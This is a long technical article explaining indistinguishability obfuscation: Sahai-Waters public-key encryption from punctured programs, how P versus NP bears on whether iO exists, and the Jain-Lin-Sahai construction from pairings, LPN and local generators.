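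The same reasoning gives witness encryption, which Jain and colleagues list as a special case of iO. Suppose someone wants to encrypt a bit b so that anyone who solves the earlier problem, finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another, can read it. They obfuscate a circuit that takes a list of 300 users and outputs b if they are all friends, and an error symbol otherwise. If no such group exists, the circuit always outputs the error symbol, whether b is 0 or 1. The two versions are then functionally equivalent, so iO hides b. The person encrypting doesn't have to know whether such a group exists.

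This scheme is weak when a group exists but nobody can find it. The circuits for b = 0 and b = 1 then differ on some input, so the definition of iO doesn't guarantee that their obfuscations are indistinguishable. To hide a secret that affects some output, cryptographers need a way to switch, without the attacker noticing, to a setting where it affects none.

### Public-key encryption from a punctured program

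Amit Sahai and Brent Waters found such a way in 2013 and used it to carry out Diffie and Hellman's plan. They start with a pseudorandom function F, a function with a secret key K whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. If two people share K, one can encrypt a 128-bit message m by choosing a random string r and sending r and F(K, r) ⊕ m to the other. The ⊕ operation flips each bit of m where F(K, r) has a 1. The recipient computes F(K, r) and flips the same bits back.

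Publishing an obfuscated version of this encryption program would make the encryption insecure. The program takes m and r as inputs, and r is visible in every encrypted message. An eavesdropper could copy r, run the public program on r and a message of all zeros, and read F(K, r) from the output. A better obfuscator would not stop this attack, because the eavesdropper only needs to run the program, not understand its code.

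Sahai and Waters repair the scheme with a pseudorandom generator G that stretches 128 bits to 256. Their program takes m and a 128-bit r, and does the following:

1. Compute y = G(r).
2. Output y and F(K, y) ⊕ m.

The public key is an obfuscation of this program and the secret key is K. To encrypt, a sender chooses r at random and runs the program. To decrypt, the recipient computes F(K, y) and removes it from the second part. An eavesdropper now sees y but not r, and cannot repeat the earlier attack without inverting the generator.

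The proof also has to cover attackers who study the obfuscated code, which contains K. No equivalent program can omit K entirely, since K affects the output on practically every input. But to read one intercepted message, an attacker needs only the value F(K, y*), where y* is the string at the front of that message. The proof therefore only has to show that the program could work without this one value.

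This requires a pseudorandom function F whose key K can be punctured at an input y*. The punctured key K{y*} computes F(K, y) for every y except y*, and F(K, y*) still looks random to someone who holds the punctured key. A standard construction uses a binary tree with K at the root. A length-doubling generator turns the value at each node into two new values, one for each branch. The bits of y determine a path from the root, and F(K, y) is the value at its end. Puncturing the key deletes the values on the path to y* and keeps the value just off the path at each level. For the three-bit input 010, the punctured key consists of the values at nodes 1, 00 and 011, which are enough to compute the other seven outputs but not F(K, 010). For a 256-bit input, it consists of 256 values of 128 bits each, or four kilobytes.

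The security proof describes four versions of the situation an eavesdropper faces. Version 0 is the real one, and each of the others makes one change that no efficient eavesdropper can detect.

| Version | Key inside the public program | The string y* | What masks the message | Why the change goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | K | G(r*) for a random r* | F(K, y*) | – |
| 1 | K | random 256 bits | F(K, y*) | security of the generator |
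| 2 | K{y*} | random 256 bits | F(K, y*) | iO |
| 3 | K{y*} | random 256 bits | random 128 bits | security of the punctured key |

The move to version 1 works because the seed r* appears only inside G(r*). An eavesdropper who noticed the change could tell the generator's output from a random string.

In version 2, the programs with K and K{y*} must be functionally equivalent, and they almost certainly are because y* is random. G can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so a random y* is one of its outputs with probability at most 2^(−128). If y* is not an output of G, no input r leads the public program to y*, and the program never uses the value missing from K{y*}. It therefore gives the same answers with either key, and once the two programs are padded to equal size, iO hides which key is inside.

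By version 3 the eavesdropper has seen only the punctured key, so F(K, y*) looks random and we can replace it with an actual random string. That string appears nowhere else, so the eavesdropper learns nothing about the message it masks.

If the eavesdropper's best advantages at the three changes are ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, they can distinguish a real encryption of m from version 3 with advantage at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + 2^(−128).

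Version 3 is the same for every message, so an attacker's advantage in telling encryptions of two messages apart is at most twice this sum. Versions 1 to 3 exist only in the proof, and the public key people use always contains the full K.

The order of the changes matters because, in version 0, entering r* makes the program compute F(K, y*), which a program with the punctured key could not do. Puncturing first would therefore produce two programs that differ on that input, and iO would not apply. *Program Obfuscation II* does puncture first, but it also stores the value F(K, y*) inside the program so that its outputs stay the same. The notes then make y* random and delete the stored value, which no input can make the program use by then. This route applies iO twice, while making y* random first applies it once.

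The scheme matters because cryptographers could apply the same method to many other problems, even though public-key encryption itself had existed for decades. According to Jain and colleagues, iO and one-way functions together are enough to build much of cryptography, including things that nobody knows how to build without iO or closely related tools. For example, any number of people can agree on a shared secret key after each publishes a single message, with no trusted party to set up the system. They also mention that finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem outside cryptography, is hard if iO and their other assumptions hold.

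iO and one-way functions do not seem to be enough for everything. *Program Obfuscation II* considers fully homomorphic encryption, where one would like to publish an obfuscated program that decrypts two encrypted bits, combines them and encrypts the result again. The secret key affects the outcome for every pair of ciphertexts, so puncturing at one point is not enough, and the proof has to change the program one input at a time. It succeeds only with an extra ingredient, an encryption scheme that has fake public keys under which the ciphertext carries no information about the message. The notes cite a proof by Bitansky, Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan that no standard, "black-box" construction can get fully homomorphic encryption from iO and one-way permutations alone.

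### Stronger and more specialised definitions

Differing-inputs obfuscation, which Barak and colleagues proposed alongside iO, would close the gap in witness encryption directly. It requires the obfuscations of two equal-size circuits to be indistinguishable whenever no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the circuits differ, even if many such inputs exist. Boyle and colleagues' theorem gives this property for circuits that differ on only polynomially many inputs.

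There is good reason to doubt that general differing-inputs obfuscation is possible. In 2014 Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi and Daniel Wichs considered two circuits, one that always outputs 0 and one that outputs 1 only when it receives a validly signed document. Without the signing key, nobody can find an input on which they differ. Now give the attacker a helper program that takes the code of any circuit, signs a short digest of that code, runs the circuit on the digest and signature, and returns the result. The helper distinguishes obfuscated versions of the two circuits, just as T distinguished V from Z. If someone can obfuscate this helper well enough that it never reveals a usable signature, then general differing-inputs obfuscation fails against attackers with side information. It seems more plausible that this one program can be protected than that all programs can, so many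 cryptographers avoid relying on the general definition.

Lockable obfuscation gives a much stronger guarantee than iO, but only for a narrow class of programs. In *Lockable Obfuscation*, Goyal, Koppula and Waters start with a program P, a message and a lock value. The obfuscated program runs P on its input and outputs the message if the result equals the lock value. Otherwise it outputs an error symbol, except with tiny probability. If the lock value is random and the attacker does not know it, the obfuscated program is indistinguishable from one that a simulator produces knowing only the sizes of P and the message. The attacker therefore learns nothing about P beyond its size.

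Goyal and colleagues base this on a single standard assumption, the hardness of learning with errors (LWE), which is the problem of solving linear equations modulo an integer when every equation has a small error. Wichs and Zirdelis independently obtained nearly the same result. Polynomial hardness is enough because the proof relies on the unpredictable lock value and does not have to go through the inputs one by one. However, to anyone who can't produce the lock value, the program appears to reject every input. This suits a password checker or an encrypted file with hidden access rules, but not a program that has to give informative answers to ordinary inputs.

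Another option is to keep the full black-box standard, called ideal obfuscation, and prove that an obfuscator meets it in an idealised model. In the random oracle model, everyone can query a shared function whose outputs are truly random. A password checker can then store the oracle's value at the password p and compare it with the value at the input x, which reveals nothing about p except whether x matches it. But Goldwasser and Rothblum note that the general impossibility theorem still holds in this model. They also constructed circuits with oracle gates that even an indistinguishability obfuscator cannot obfuscate, so adding an oracle can make obfuscation harder.

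In 2023 Jain and Lin, working with Ji Luo and Daniel Wichs, obtained ideal obfuscation for ordinary circuits with a different oracle. The obfuscator has the code of the pseudorandom function behind the oracle and can build it into other parts of the construction, while the attacker can only query the oracle. The obfuscated program has to query the oracle as it runs, so its code is not an ordinary circuit that a program like T could evaluate. Using such a program in practice requires replacing the oracle with a real hash function. This makes the code self-contained, so the attack of Barak and colleagues works again on the programs they designed for it. Whether programs not designed to leak would remain secure is a matter of conjecture.

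## What P versus NP says about existence

Public-key encryption from a punctured program requires an indistinguishability obfuscator (iO), and nobody has proved that one exists. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist either. If P = NP, iO exists but one-way functions do not.

An obfuscator has to run in polynomial time to meet the definition of iO, and only this limit makes the question of existence difficult.

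### An obfuscator that takes too long

Suppose we write every circuit as a string of bits and put the strings in numerical order. Given a circuit C with s gates, an obfuscator could go through the s-gate circuits in this order and output the first one that computes the same function as C. Barak and colleagues described this obfuscator when they introduced iO.

The search always succeeds, because C itself is on the list. The output is a canonical form, so it hides the original circuit even from an attacker with unlimited time. The output might be a tidy circuit that any engineer could read, but it contains no trace of the choices that C's author made.

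The search is easy for A and B′, the three-gate circuits from the earlier example. Each gate is an AND, OR or NOT and takes its inputs from the three input bits or from earlier gates, so there are at most 97,200 descriptions to try, each checked on eight inputs. For a circuit with 100 gates and 20 input bits, there are about 10^407 descriptions, and checking one can take a million runs.

The slowness also weakens the guarantee. The proof that iO is best-possible and the argument that it protects a padded password checker both rely on the attacker being able to run the obfuscator, so neither works if the obfuscator takes exponential time. The first equivalent circuit in the list might contain the password in readable form, even if some other obfuscator could have hidden it.

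### If P equals NP

If P = NP, the obfuscator can find the first equivalent circuit without going through the list. It needs to know whether some s-gate circuit D agrees with C on every input. This does not look like an NP question, because checking a proposed D means comparing it with C on every input. But P = NP would make it easy in two steps:

1. Whether D and C differ on some input is an NP question, so if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm E answers it.
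2. Whether an equivalent s-gate circuit has a description that begins with a given string is then an NP question too, because E can check any proposed circuit. So another polynomial-time algorithm answers it.

The obfuscator can then find the first description one bit at a time, always trying 0 before 1. An attacker could invert a one-way function the same way if P = NP. With 16 bits to describe each gate, a 100-gate circuit takes 1,600 questions instead of a search through 10^407 descriptions. Jain and colleagues note that iO also exists if randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every NP problem with a small chance of error.

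A proof that iO does not exist, free of unproved assumptions like the one Barak and colleagues gave for black-box obfuscation, would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem.

If P = NP, iO would still hide how a program was written. A company that sells a cheap edition of its software could use it to remove every trace of the disabled features. But iO could not protect a password. An attacker could recover a 128-bit password bit by bit by answering 128 questions about which inputs the program accepts. The public-key encryption scheme of Sahai and Waters would also fail, because it needs a pseudorandom generator, which cannot exist if P = NP.

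### If NP is hard

If P = NP, iO exists but one-way functions do not, so iO alone cannot imply one-way functions. In 2014, Komargodski, Moran and colleagues proved in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* that iO does imply them if NP is hard in the worst case.

Their exact condition is that NP is not contained in io-BPP. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a randomised polynomial-time algorithm gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The prefix "io", short for "infinitely often", means that the algorithm only has to work for infinitely many input lengths. So the condition is that, for some NP problem, every randomised polynomial-time algorithm fails on at least one input of every sufficiently large length.

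This is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but it is still about worst cases. Nobody knows how to get one-way functions from worst-case hardness alone, but adding iO makes it possible.

The proof is short if the obfuscator never changes a circuit's function. Let Z be a circuit that outputs 0 on every input, and let r be the string of coin tosses that the obfuscator uses. The proposed one-way function is

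f(r) = iO(Z; r).

It takes the coin tosses as input and returns the obfuscated circuit. Suppose f is not one-way, so that an efficient algorithm, the inverter, can often find coin tosses that produce a given obfuscation of Z. Then anyone could use the inverter to test whether a formula C is satisfiable, after padding Z to the same size as C:

1. Obfuscate C with fresh coin tosses to get C′, and give C′ to the inverter.
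2. Take the string r that the inverter returns, and check whether iO(Z; r) equals C′.
3. Repeat this many times. If any attempt succeeds, conclude that C is unsatisfiable; otherwise conclude that it is satisfiable.

No input satisfies the formula (x1 OR x2) AND (NOT x1) AND (NOT x2), so it computes the same function as Z, and its obfuscations are indistinguishable from Z's. The inverter must therefore succeed on them about as often as on Z's, because otherwise it could be used to tell them apart. If it succeeds half the time, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is about one in a million.

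Without its last clause, the formula outputs 1 when x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. Every obfuscation of it also outputs 1 on that input, while every obfuscation of Z outputs 0. No coin tosses can make the obfuscator turn Z into such a circuit, so the inverter always fails.

This test would solve satisfiability, and with it every NP problem, for infinitely many input lengths. That contradicts the assumption that NP is hard, so f must be one-way. The test never classifies a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable. For an obfuscator that never makes mistakes, Komargodski and colleagues therefore need to assume only that no algorithm with this one-sided error solves every NP problem. The obfuscator only has to handle 3-SAT formulas.

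The argument fails if the obfuscator has even a negligible chance of changing the function. A few strings r might then turn Z into an obfuscation of a satisfiable C, and the inverter might find those strings. Komargodski and colleagues avoid this problem by counting strings instead of asking whether one exists. They obfuscate Z, then obfuscate the result to get W. They then take an obfuscation of C and a separate obfuscation of Z, and estimate how many strings of coin tosses would turn each of these obfuscations into W.

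If C is satisfiable, the obfuscator errs on almost all the strings that make it turn C into W, so there are far fewer such strings for C than for Z. If C is unsatisfiable, the two counts must be close, because otherwise an efficient algorithm could use the difference to tell obfuscations of C and Z apart. The proof estimates a count by using the inverter to look for a string whose hash also begins with k chosen bits. Each extra bit eliminates about half the candidates, so if there are 1,000 suitable strings, the inverter starts to fail at around k = 10. This version of the proof needs an obfuscator for all polynomial-size circuits and the full condition about io-BPP.

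Komargodski and colleagues also give a second proof, which starts from an NP problem that is hard on average. A verifier sends a random secret under witness encryption, and a prover who knows a solution to the problem decrypts the secret and sends it back. The verifier learns nothing about the solution because it already knew the secret. If there is no solution, iO hides the secret, so a cheating prover can only guess. An earlier theorem by Rafail Ostrovsky turns a protocol like this into a one-way function. This proof needs a stronger assumption about NP, but it works even if the obfuscator makes rare mistakes, and the obfuscator still only has to handle 3-SAT formulas.

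### The possible cases

| Case | Does iO exist? | Would it be of use? |
|---|---|---|
| P = NP | Yes | It would hide how a program was written, but could not protect keys or passwords |
| NP is hard in the worst case, but one-way functions do not exist | No | – |
| One-way functions exist | Perhaps | It would give public-key encryption and much else, if it ran fast enough |

The table leaves out some less likely possibilities. P and NP could differ even though efficient randomised algorithms solve every NP problem, in which case iO exists. NP problems could also be easy for infinitely many input lengths and hard for the rest, and the theorem does not cover that case. Komargodski and colleagues observe that, apart from that case, NP is contained in BPP exactly when iO exists and one-way functions do not.

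The middle row includes what Impagliazzo called Pessiland, where some NP problems are hard even on average but one-way functions do not exist. People there would have neither fast algorithms for these problems nor cryptography based on their hardness. iO could not exist in Pessiland because it could be used to build one-way functions from the hard problems.

In the last row, one-way functions alone do not guarantee iO. One-way functions and iO together give public-key encryption, so if one-way functions exist but public-key encryption is impossible, iO is impossible too.

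### Where P versus NP stands

As of 5 December 2026, nobody had published a proof that P equals NP or that it doesn't. Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, Fortnow considers P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. He writes on Computational Complexity that there are no good approaches to it.

The closest recent result is November's proof of VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers had seen it as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. But algebraic circuits can be much easier to analyse, and Fortnow gives an example on Computational Complexity. One can test whether an algebraic circuit of moderate degree always gives zero by feeding it random numbers, because a nonzero polynomial rarely gives zero at a random point. One can also compare two such circuits by testing their difference. Random testing does not work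 for Boolean circuits, which may output 1 on only one of their 2^n inputs.

Rumours of unpublished results add some uncertainty. Aaronson says he is "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back at least one major cryptographic discovery, but much less sure what it is. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. A practical algorithm for NP problems would break that encryption too, so the advice is weak evidence that the agency does not know of one. Basu and Sabin point out that AI could find shortcuts for the problems behind today's encryption even if P ≠ NP, so a break in a particular cryptosystem would not show that P = NP.

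A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out the first row of the table but would not show that iO exists. A proof of P = NP would show that iO exists, but if the algorithm behind the proof were too slow to use, the obfuscator that finds the first equivalent circuit could be too.

### Three claims about existence

People who say that "iO exists" may mean that it exists unconditionally, that it exists under stated assumptions, or that someone could use it.

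Nobody has proved unconditionally that iO exists. Such a proof would show that either one-way functions exist or NP problems are easy for infinitely many input lengths, which would rule out the middle row of the table. That would be a major result even outside the study of obfuscation. The proof would not have to settle P versus NP, since iO is compatible with either answer.

Jain and colleagues proved the conditional claim, using assumptions about pairings, noisy linear equations and a simple kind of pseudorandom generator. They consider the main question, whether iO is feasible, answered "until we resolve the P vs. NP question". If P = NP, their assumptions are false, but iO exists anyway. It remains uncertain whether iO exists if P ≠ NP and at least one of the assumptions is false. An attack on one of the assumptions would invalidate this proof but wouldn't show that iO is impossible,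 because a different construction might still work.

iO could exist in either sense and still be too slow to use. An obfuscator that takes λ^10 steps runs in polynomial time, but at λ = 128 and a billion steps a second it would need about 37,000 years. Jain and colleagues describe their construction as quite complex and list practical efficiency as a highly important open problem. As a first step, they would welcome a faster scheme based on new assumptions, if cryptographers had rigorously tried to break those assumptions.

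## Building iO from pairings, noisy equations and local generators

The first candidate construction of iO, from 2013, depended on a new tool called multilinear maps, which attackers repeatedly broke. In 2015 cryptographers reduced the problem of building iO to building a special kind of functional encryption, but at the time the only known way to build that used iO. In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai found another way, proving that iO exists if certain assumptions hold. Earlier researchers had introduced those assumptions for other purposes.

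### The first candidate

In 2013 Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry, Shai Halevi, Mariana Raykova, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters published the first mathematical candidate for a general-purpose obfuscator. It begins by turning a circuit into a sequence of matrices. To compute x1 AND x2, for example, take two invertible matrices A and B for which AB and BA differ, and multiply four matrices, each selected by one input bit:

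| Step | Bit read | Matrix if the bit is 0 | Matrix if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | I | A |
| 2 | x2 | I | B |
| 3 | x1 | I | A⁻¹ |
| 4 | x2 | I | B⁻¹ |

Here I is the identity matrix, which has no effect in a product. If either bit is 0, the other matrices cancel and the product is I. If both bits are 1, the product is ABA⁻¹B⁻¹, which is not I. David Barrington had shown in the 1980s that A and B can each be replaced by a whole sequence, which allows the trick to be nested, and that 5×5 matrices are enough. Each layer of gates makes the sequence up to four times as long. Ten layers can take about a million steps, so the method only suits shallow circuits, whose number of layers grows as the logarithm of their size.

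The obfuscator then randomises the sequence. It picks random invertible matrices R1, R2 and R3 and replaces M1, M2, M3 and M4 by

M1R1⁻¹, R1M2R2⁻¹, R2M3R3⁻¹, R3M4.

The random matrices cancel in the product. Someone who sees only the four new matrices for a single input learns nothing except their product. But an obfuscated program has to contain both matrices for each step, which allows two attacks. A user could multiply one of the matrices for step 1 by the inverse of the other to get A. They could also choose the matrix for x1 = 1 in step 1 and the matrix for x1 = 0 in step 3, a combination that no genuine input produces.

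Garg and colleagues added more randomness to prevent such mixed inputs, and encoded every matrix entry with a multilinear map. A multilinear map hides numbers but lets anyone add them, multiply them up to a fixed number of times, and test whether the final result is zero. The user can multiply out the whole sequence and learn the output, but can't read or invert the individual matrices. For deeper circuits, they encrypted the program with fully homomorphic encryption. They needed to obfuscate only a shallow circuit that decrypts the result after checking that the user ran the encrypted program correctly.

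The multilinear maps were the weak point. In the proposed maps, each encoding contains random noise, and a successful zero test produces a number that depends on the noise and on the map's secret parameters. Attackers collected many of these numbers and solved for the secrets. Designers repaired the maps, but attackers broke many of the repairs. Jain and colleagues recall that most constructions of this period had no security proof from a simple assumption. Those that did have a proof often relied on an assumption invented for the purpose. Because the assumptions were so new, each attack made the surviving ones harder to trust.

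### Unrolling functional encryption one bit at a time

In functional encryption, a key for a function f lets its holder learn f(x) from an encryption of x, and nothing else about x. More exactly, someone with the key for f cannot distinguish encryptions of x₀ and x₁ if f(x₀) = f(x₁). *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Compact Functional Encryption* (Ananth and Jain) and *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Functional Encryption* (Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan, 2015) showed at roughly the same time that functional encryption is enough to build iO if encryption is fast, even if the scheme supports only a single key. Ananth and Jain call a scheme compact if the time needed to encrypt x depends only on the security parameter and the length of x, and not on the size of f or the length of its output.

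In simplified form, the obfuscator handles a circuit C with n input bits by setting up n + 1 copies of the encryption scheme, numbered from 0 to n, and publishing the following:

1. An encryption, under copy 0, of C, an empty string of input bits and a random seed.
2. For each copy i below n, a key for a function that takes C, a string p of i bits and a seed, and returns two encryptions under copy i + 1. One contains C and p followed by 0, the other C and p followed by 1, each with a new seed.
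3. For copy n, a key for the function that takes C and a complete input x and returns C(x).

To run the program on 101, the user decrypts the first ciphertext and gets encryptions for the strings 0 and 1. The user keeps the one for 1, decrypts it to get encryptions for 10 and 11, keeps the one for 10, and decrypts that to get the one for 101. Decrypting that ciphertext with the last key gives C(101). The published program is one ciphertext and n + 1 keys, but users can reach 2^n ciphertexts from it. C is part of the encrypted message because functional encryption hides messages but not functions.

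Compactness keeps the keys from growing exponentially with the number of input bits. The function for copy i has to encrypt twice under copy i + 1. If each encryption took as long as running the function for copy i + 1, the functions would double in size at every step towards copy 0. For 100 input bits, the function for copy 0 would be about 10^30 times as large as C. In a compact scheme, the time to encrypt depends only on the message, so all the functions are about the same size.

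A partial saving is enough. Suppose encryption for a function of size s takes q × s^(1−ε) steps, where q depends on the security parameter and the message length, and ε is a constant between 0 and 1. Two encryptions take 2q × s^(1−ε) steps, so the sizes settle near (2q)^(1/ε). With q = 1,000 and ε = 1/2, they settle at about four million gates, regardless of the number of input bits.

In Ananth and Jain's construction, the obfuscated program has one ciphertext that hides the circuit, two ciphertexts for each input bit (one for 0 and one for 1), and a key that works on a set of ciphertexts at once. A program with 100 input bits therefore has 201 ciphertexts, and the user selects 101 of them, the circuit's and one for each input bit. They build a scheme that combines i + 1 separately encrypted messages from one that combines i, so they too add one input at a time. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi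 and Park, 2025) avoids this inefficient recursion by using matrix products, but relies on a newer lattice assumption.

In 2015 the new route seemed circular because, as Ananth and Jain noted, all known compact functional encryption schemes for general functions used iO. Cryptographers could build non-compact schemes from LWE, or even from ordinary public-key encryption, but the recursion required compactness.

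### Why the proof needs subexponential hardness

The security proof switches from C₀ to C₁ one input at a time. During the switch, the encrypted messages contain both circuits and a counter j, and the program uses C₁ for inputs below j and C₀ for the others. Increasing j by one changes which circuit the program uses on a single input x. The last key gives the same answer either way, because C₀(x) = C₁(x), so functional encryption hides the change. The coins used to encrypt the message for x come from a seed in an earlier ciphertext, so the proof must first puncture that seed, as Sahai and Waters did for public-key encryption. The proof also stores the ciphertext for x in the program during this step.

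The counter has to pass all 2^n inputs, so the bound on an attacker's advantage is roughly 2^n times the bound for functional encryption. Suppose attackers on the encryption scheme have an advantage of at most 2^(−κ^c), where κ is that scheme's own security parameter and c is a positive constant. This is a form of subexponential hardness. The obfuscator can set κ = (n + λ)^(1/c), which gives

2^n × 2^(−(n + λ)) = 2^(−λ).

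For n = 100, λ = 128 and c = 1/2, the encryption scheme needs κ = 51,984. That is slow, but the running time is still polynomial. Polynomial hardness guarantees only that the advantage is negligible, and a negligible function can shrink as slowly as κ^(−log₂ κ). To get that below 2^(−n), κ would have to exceed 2^√n, which is 2^100 for a circuit with 10,000 input bits.

Ananth and Jain write that subexponential hardness "seems" inherent in iO, but they know of no formal proof. Jain and Jin's later method avoids the exponential loss only for circuits with short proofs of equivalence.

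### Reducing the task to one multiplication

To build compact functional encryption for every circuit, it is enough to build it for very simple functions. This is because a randomised encoding can replace a complicated computation C(x) with a simple one that uses x and some random coins. Anyone can work out C(x) from the result, but nothing else about x. The encoding can be chosen so that each bit of the result depends on only a constant number of bits of x and the coins. Functions with this property are called local, and they form the class NC0.

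An encoding of a circuit with m gates needs at least about m fresh random bits, and a ciphertext that contained them all would be too long. Instead, the ciphertext contains a shorter seed, which a pseudorandom generator stretches into the random bits. The generator has to be local too, or the whole computation would no longer be simple. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN over Fp, DLIN, and PRGs in NC0*, emphasise that a small saving in encryption time makes functional encryption much more powerful. It leads to iO if encryption takes time m^(1−ε), up to factors that depend on the security parameter, but is no more powerful than ordinary public-key encryption if encryption takes time polynomial in the circuit's size.

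A local function is a polynomial of low degree. For example, for bits a and b, a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab, which has degree 2. Any function of five bits has degree at most 5. The degree determines how many hidden values the scheme has to multiply together.

Pairings can multiply hidden values once. They use a group with p elements, where p is a large prime, and a fixed element g. The element g^x encodes the number x, and for suitable groups nobody knows how to recover a random x efficiently on an ordinary computer. Multiplying g^x by g^y gives g^(x+y), so anyone can add hidden numbers. The pairing takes g^x and g^y and returns h^(xy), where h is a fixed element of a second group. The pairing can't be applied again to elements of this second group, but anyone can check whether the result encodes 0 or 1 by comparing it with h^0 and h^1. Pairings therefore let anyone evaluate polynomials of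 degree 2 on hidden numbers and read the answers when they are bits.

Degree 2 is too low for the encoding. Jain and colleagues note in their survey that each output of a suitable local generator must depend on at least five seed bits, and that known randomised encodings have a locality of at least four. Earlier researchers had reduced the requirement for iO to multilinear maps of degree 3, but this did not help because the only candidates were the maps that attackers had been breaking. Others reduced the requirement to pairings by adding new kinds of generators, but attackers soon broke some of those too.

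### The assumptions

In August 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai posted the first security proof for iO based entirely on well-studied problems. The proof used four assumptions, which their 2022 paper reduced to three. Each is an assumption that efficient algorithms cannot distinguish certain data from random data.

| Assumption | What looks random | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DLIN, for pairings | g^(r+s), given g^x, g^y, g^(xr) and g^(ys) for random x, y, r, s | The group has prime order p, and p has λ bits |
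| LPN over a large field | sA + e modulo p, given a random matrix A, for a random secret vector s of length ℓ | Polynomially many equations. Each entry of e is a random number modulo p with probability 1/ℓ^δ, and otherwise 0 |
| Local generator | G(σ), for a random seed σ of n bits | The output has n^(1+τ) bits, each of which depends on a constant number of seed bits |
| LWE (2020 and 2021 versions only) | sA + e modulo p, given a random matrix A, for a random secret vector s of length k | Every entry of e is small, at most polynomial in k. The modulus is larger than the errors by a factor of 2^(k^ε) |

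The constants δ, τ and ε must be positive but can be arbitrarily small. All the assumptions must hold in subexponential form, meaning that polynomial-time attackers have an advantage of at most 2^(−λ^c) for some constant c > 0.

Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham introduced DLIN in 2004. To test whether a number z equals r + s, an attacker could check whether x·y·z = y·(xr) + x·(ys). The left side multiplies three hidden numbers, but a pairing can multiply only two. The August 2020 version uses a related assumption called SXDH, for pairings that combine elements of two different groups.

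LPN would be easy without the errors, because Gaussian elimination would recover s from about ℓ equations. With ℓ = 10,000 and δ = 1/4, about one equation in ten has an error. If an attacker picked 10,000 equations at random, all of them would be correct only about once in 10^458 attempts. According to Jain, Lin and Sahai, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, every known attack takes at least about 2^(ℓ^(1−δ)) steps, which here is 2^1000. They trace the problem to the 1950s, when coding theorists began to study random linear codes. Cryptographers have used a version with arithmetic modulo 2 since 1994, and defined the version for general fields in 2009.

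Oded Goldreich proposed the best-known local generator about 20 years before the theorem. It computes each output bit by applying the same short formula to a few seed bits, whose positions the designer picks at random and publishes. One much-studied formula is x1 XOR x2 XOR x3 XOR (x4 AND x5). With τ = 1/4, a seed of 10,000 bits would give 100,000 output bits.

The theorem's assumptions about LPN and local generators can be based on search problems, in which an attacker has to find a solution. The LPN assumption follows if recovering the secret s is subexponentially hard. Local generators exist if random local functions of a suitable kind are hard enough to invert. No such reduction is known for DLIN, so the theorem has to assume directly that g^(r+s) looks random.

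### How one multiplication can suffice

Jain and colleagues split the seed's information into a public part and a private part. Only the private part has to go through the pairing, so the computation can have high degree in the public part as long as it has degree 2 in the private part. Suppose the generator maps an n-bit seed σ to m output bits, each of which depends on five seed bits. The polynomial f_i computes output bit i.

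The first step hides the seed in an LPN instance. The encryptor picks A, s and e as in the table, with one equation for each seed bit, and publishes A and

b = sA + e + σ modulo p.

By the LPN assumption, b looks random and hides σ. Subtracting sA from b gives σ + e, which agrees with σ wherever e is zero. So f_i(b − sA) is the correct output unless one of the five seed bits it uses has an error.

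This polynomial has degree 5 in s, which is too high, so the private part stores every product of up to three entries of s. A term such as s1·s2·s3·s4·s5 then becomes the product of two stored numbers, s1·s2·s3 and s4·s5. There are about ℓ³ stored products, so choosing ℓ = n^(1/3) keeps their number proportional to n. The polynomial can have any constant degree in the entries of A and b, because they are public.

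A small fraction of the outputs are still wrong. Storing a correction for each output would fix this, but the list would be as long as the output, so the scheme would no longer be compact. A list of only the nonzero corrections would be short, but the program would also need their positions. Making these positions public would reveal information about the errors in the LPN instance, which must stay secret, and keeping the positions private would seem to raise the degree again.

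The solution is to store the corrections as products of small matrices. Suppose a block of 10,000 outputs has three errors. Arrange its corrections in a 100-by-100 matrix, which has only three nonzero entries and therefore rank at most 3. It can be written as UV, where U has 100 rows and three columns, and V has three rows and 100 columns. U and V contain 600 numbers in total instead of 10,000. Each entry of UV is a sum of products of one number from U and one from V, so it has degree 2. The corrected output is

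f_i(b − sA) + (UV)_i,

where (UV)_i is the entry of UV for output i. The program computes this expression in the same way for every output, so it does not reveal which outputs were wrong.

Each block generally has about ℓ^δ outputs and only a few errors. The errors are spread fairly evenly because Goldreich's generator selects the seed bits for each output at random. If a block has too many errors, the encryptor sets both parts of the seed to zero. This ruins the output but occurs with subexponentially small probability.

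The method saves space only when blocks are large, because U and V contain numbers modulo p while each output is a single bit. If p has 128 bits, the 600 numbers take up 76,800 bits, compared with 10,000 bits of output. With three errors in each block, a block needs more than about 590,000 outputs before the method saves space. This doesn't affect a proof that iO exists, which only requires a saving once blocks are large enough.

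The same preprocessing works for other local functions, including randomised encodings. Functional encryption schemes based on DLIN can compute polynomials that have constant degree in a public input and degree 2 in a private one. These schemes and the preprocessing together provide the compact encryption that the 2015 constructions needed.

### Dropping LWE and the local generator

In the 2021 version, the preprocessing produces a short result but takes a long time, because it computes every output to find the wrong ones. The recursion from functional encryption to iO needs fast encryption, since each function has to perform the encryptions for the next copy. Jain and colleagues used an earlier conversion, based on LWE, to turn a scheme with short ciphertexts into one with fast encryption. They also used LWE to extend the scheme from simple functions to all circuits and to strengthen its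 security.

Their 2022 paper removes LWE by preprocessing many inputs together. The local function must form the same products from the bits of each input, but it can add up these products with different coefficients. The total preprocessing time then grows more slowly than the total number of outputs. This also simplifies the construction. The 2021 version had six stages, including separate conversions from secret-key to public-key encryption and from weak to strong security, and the new version skips most of the six.

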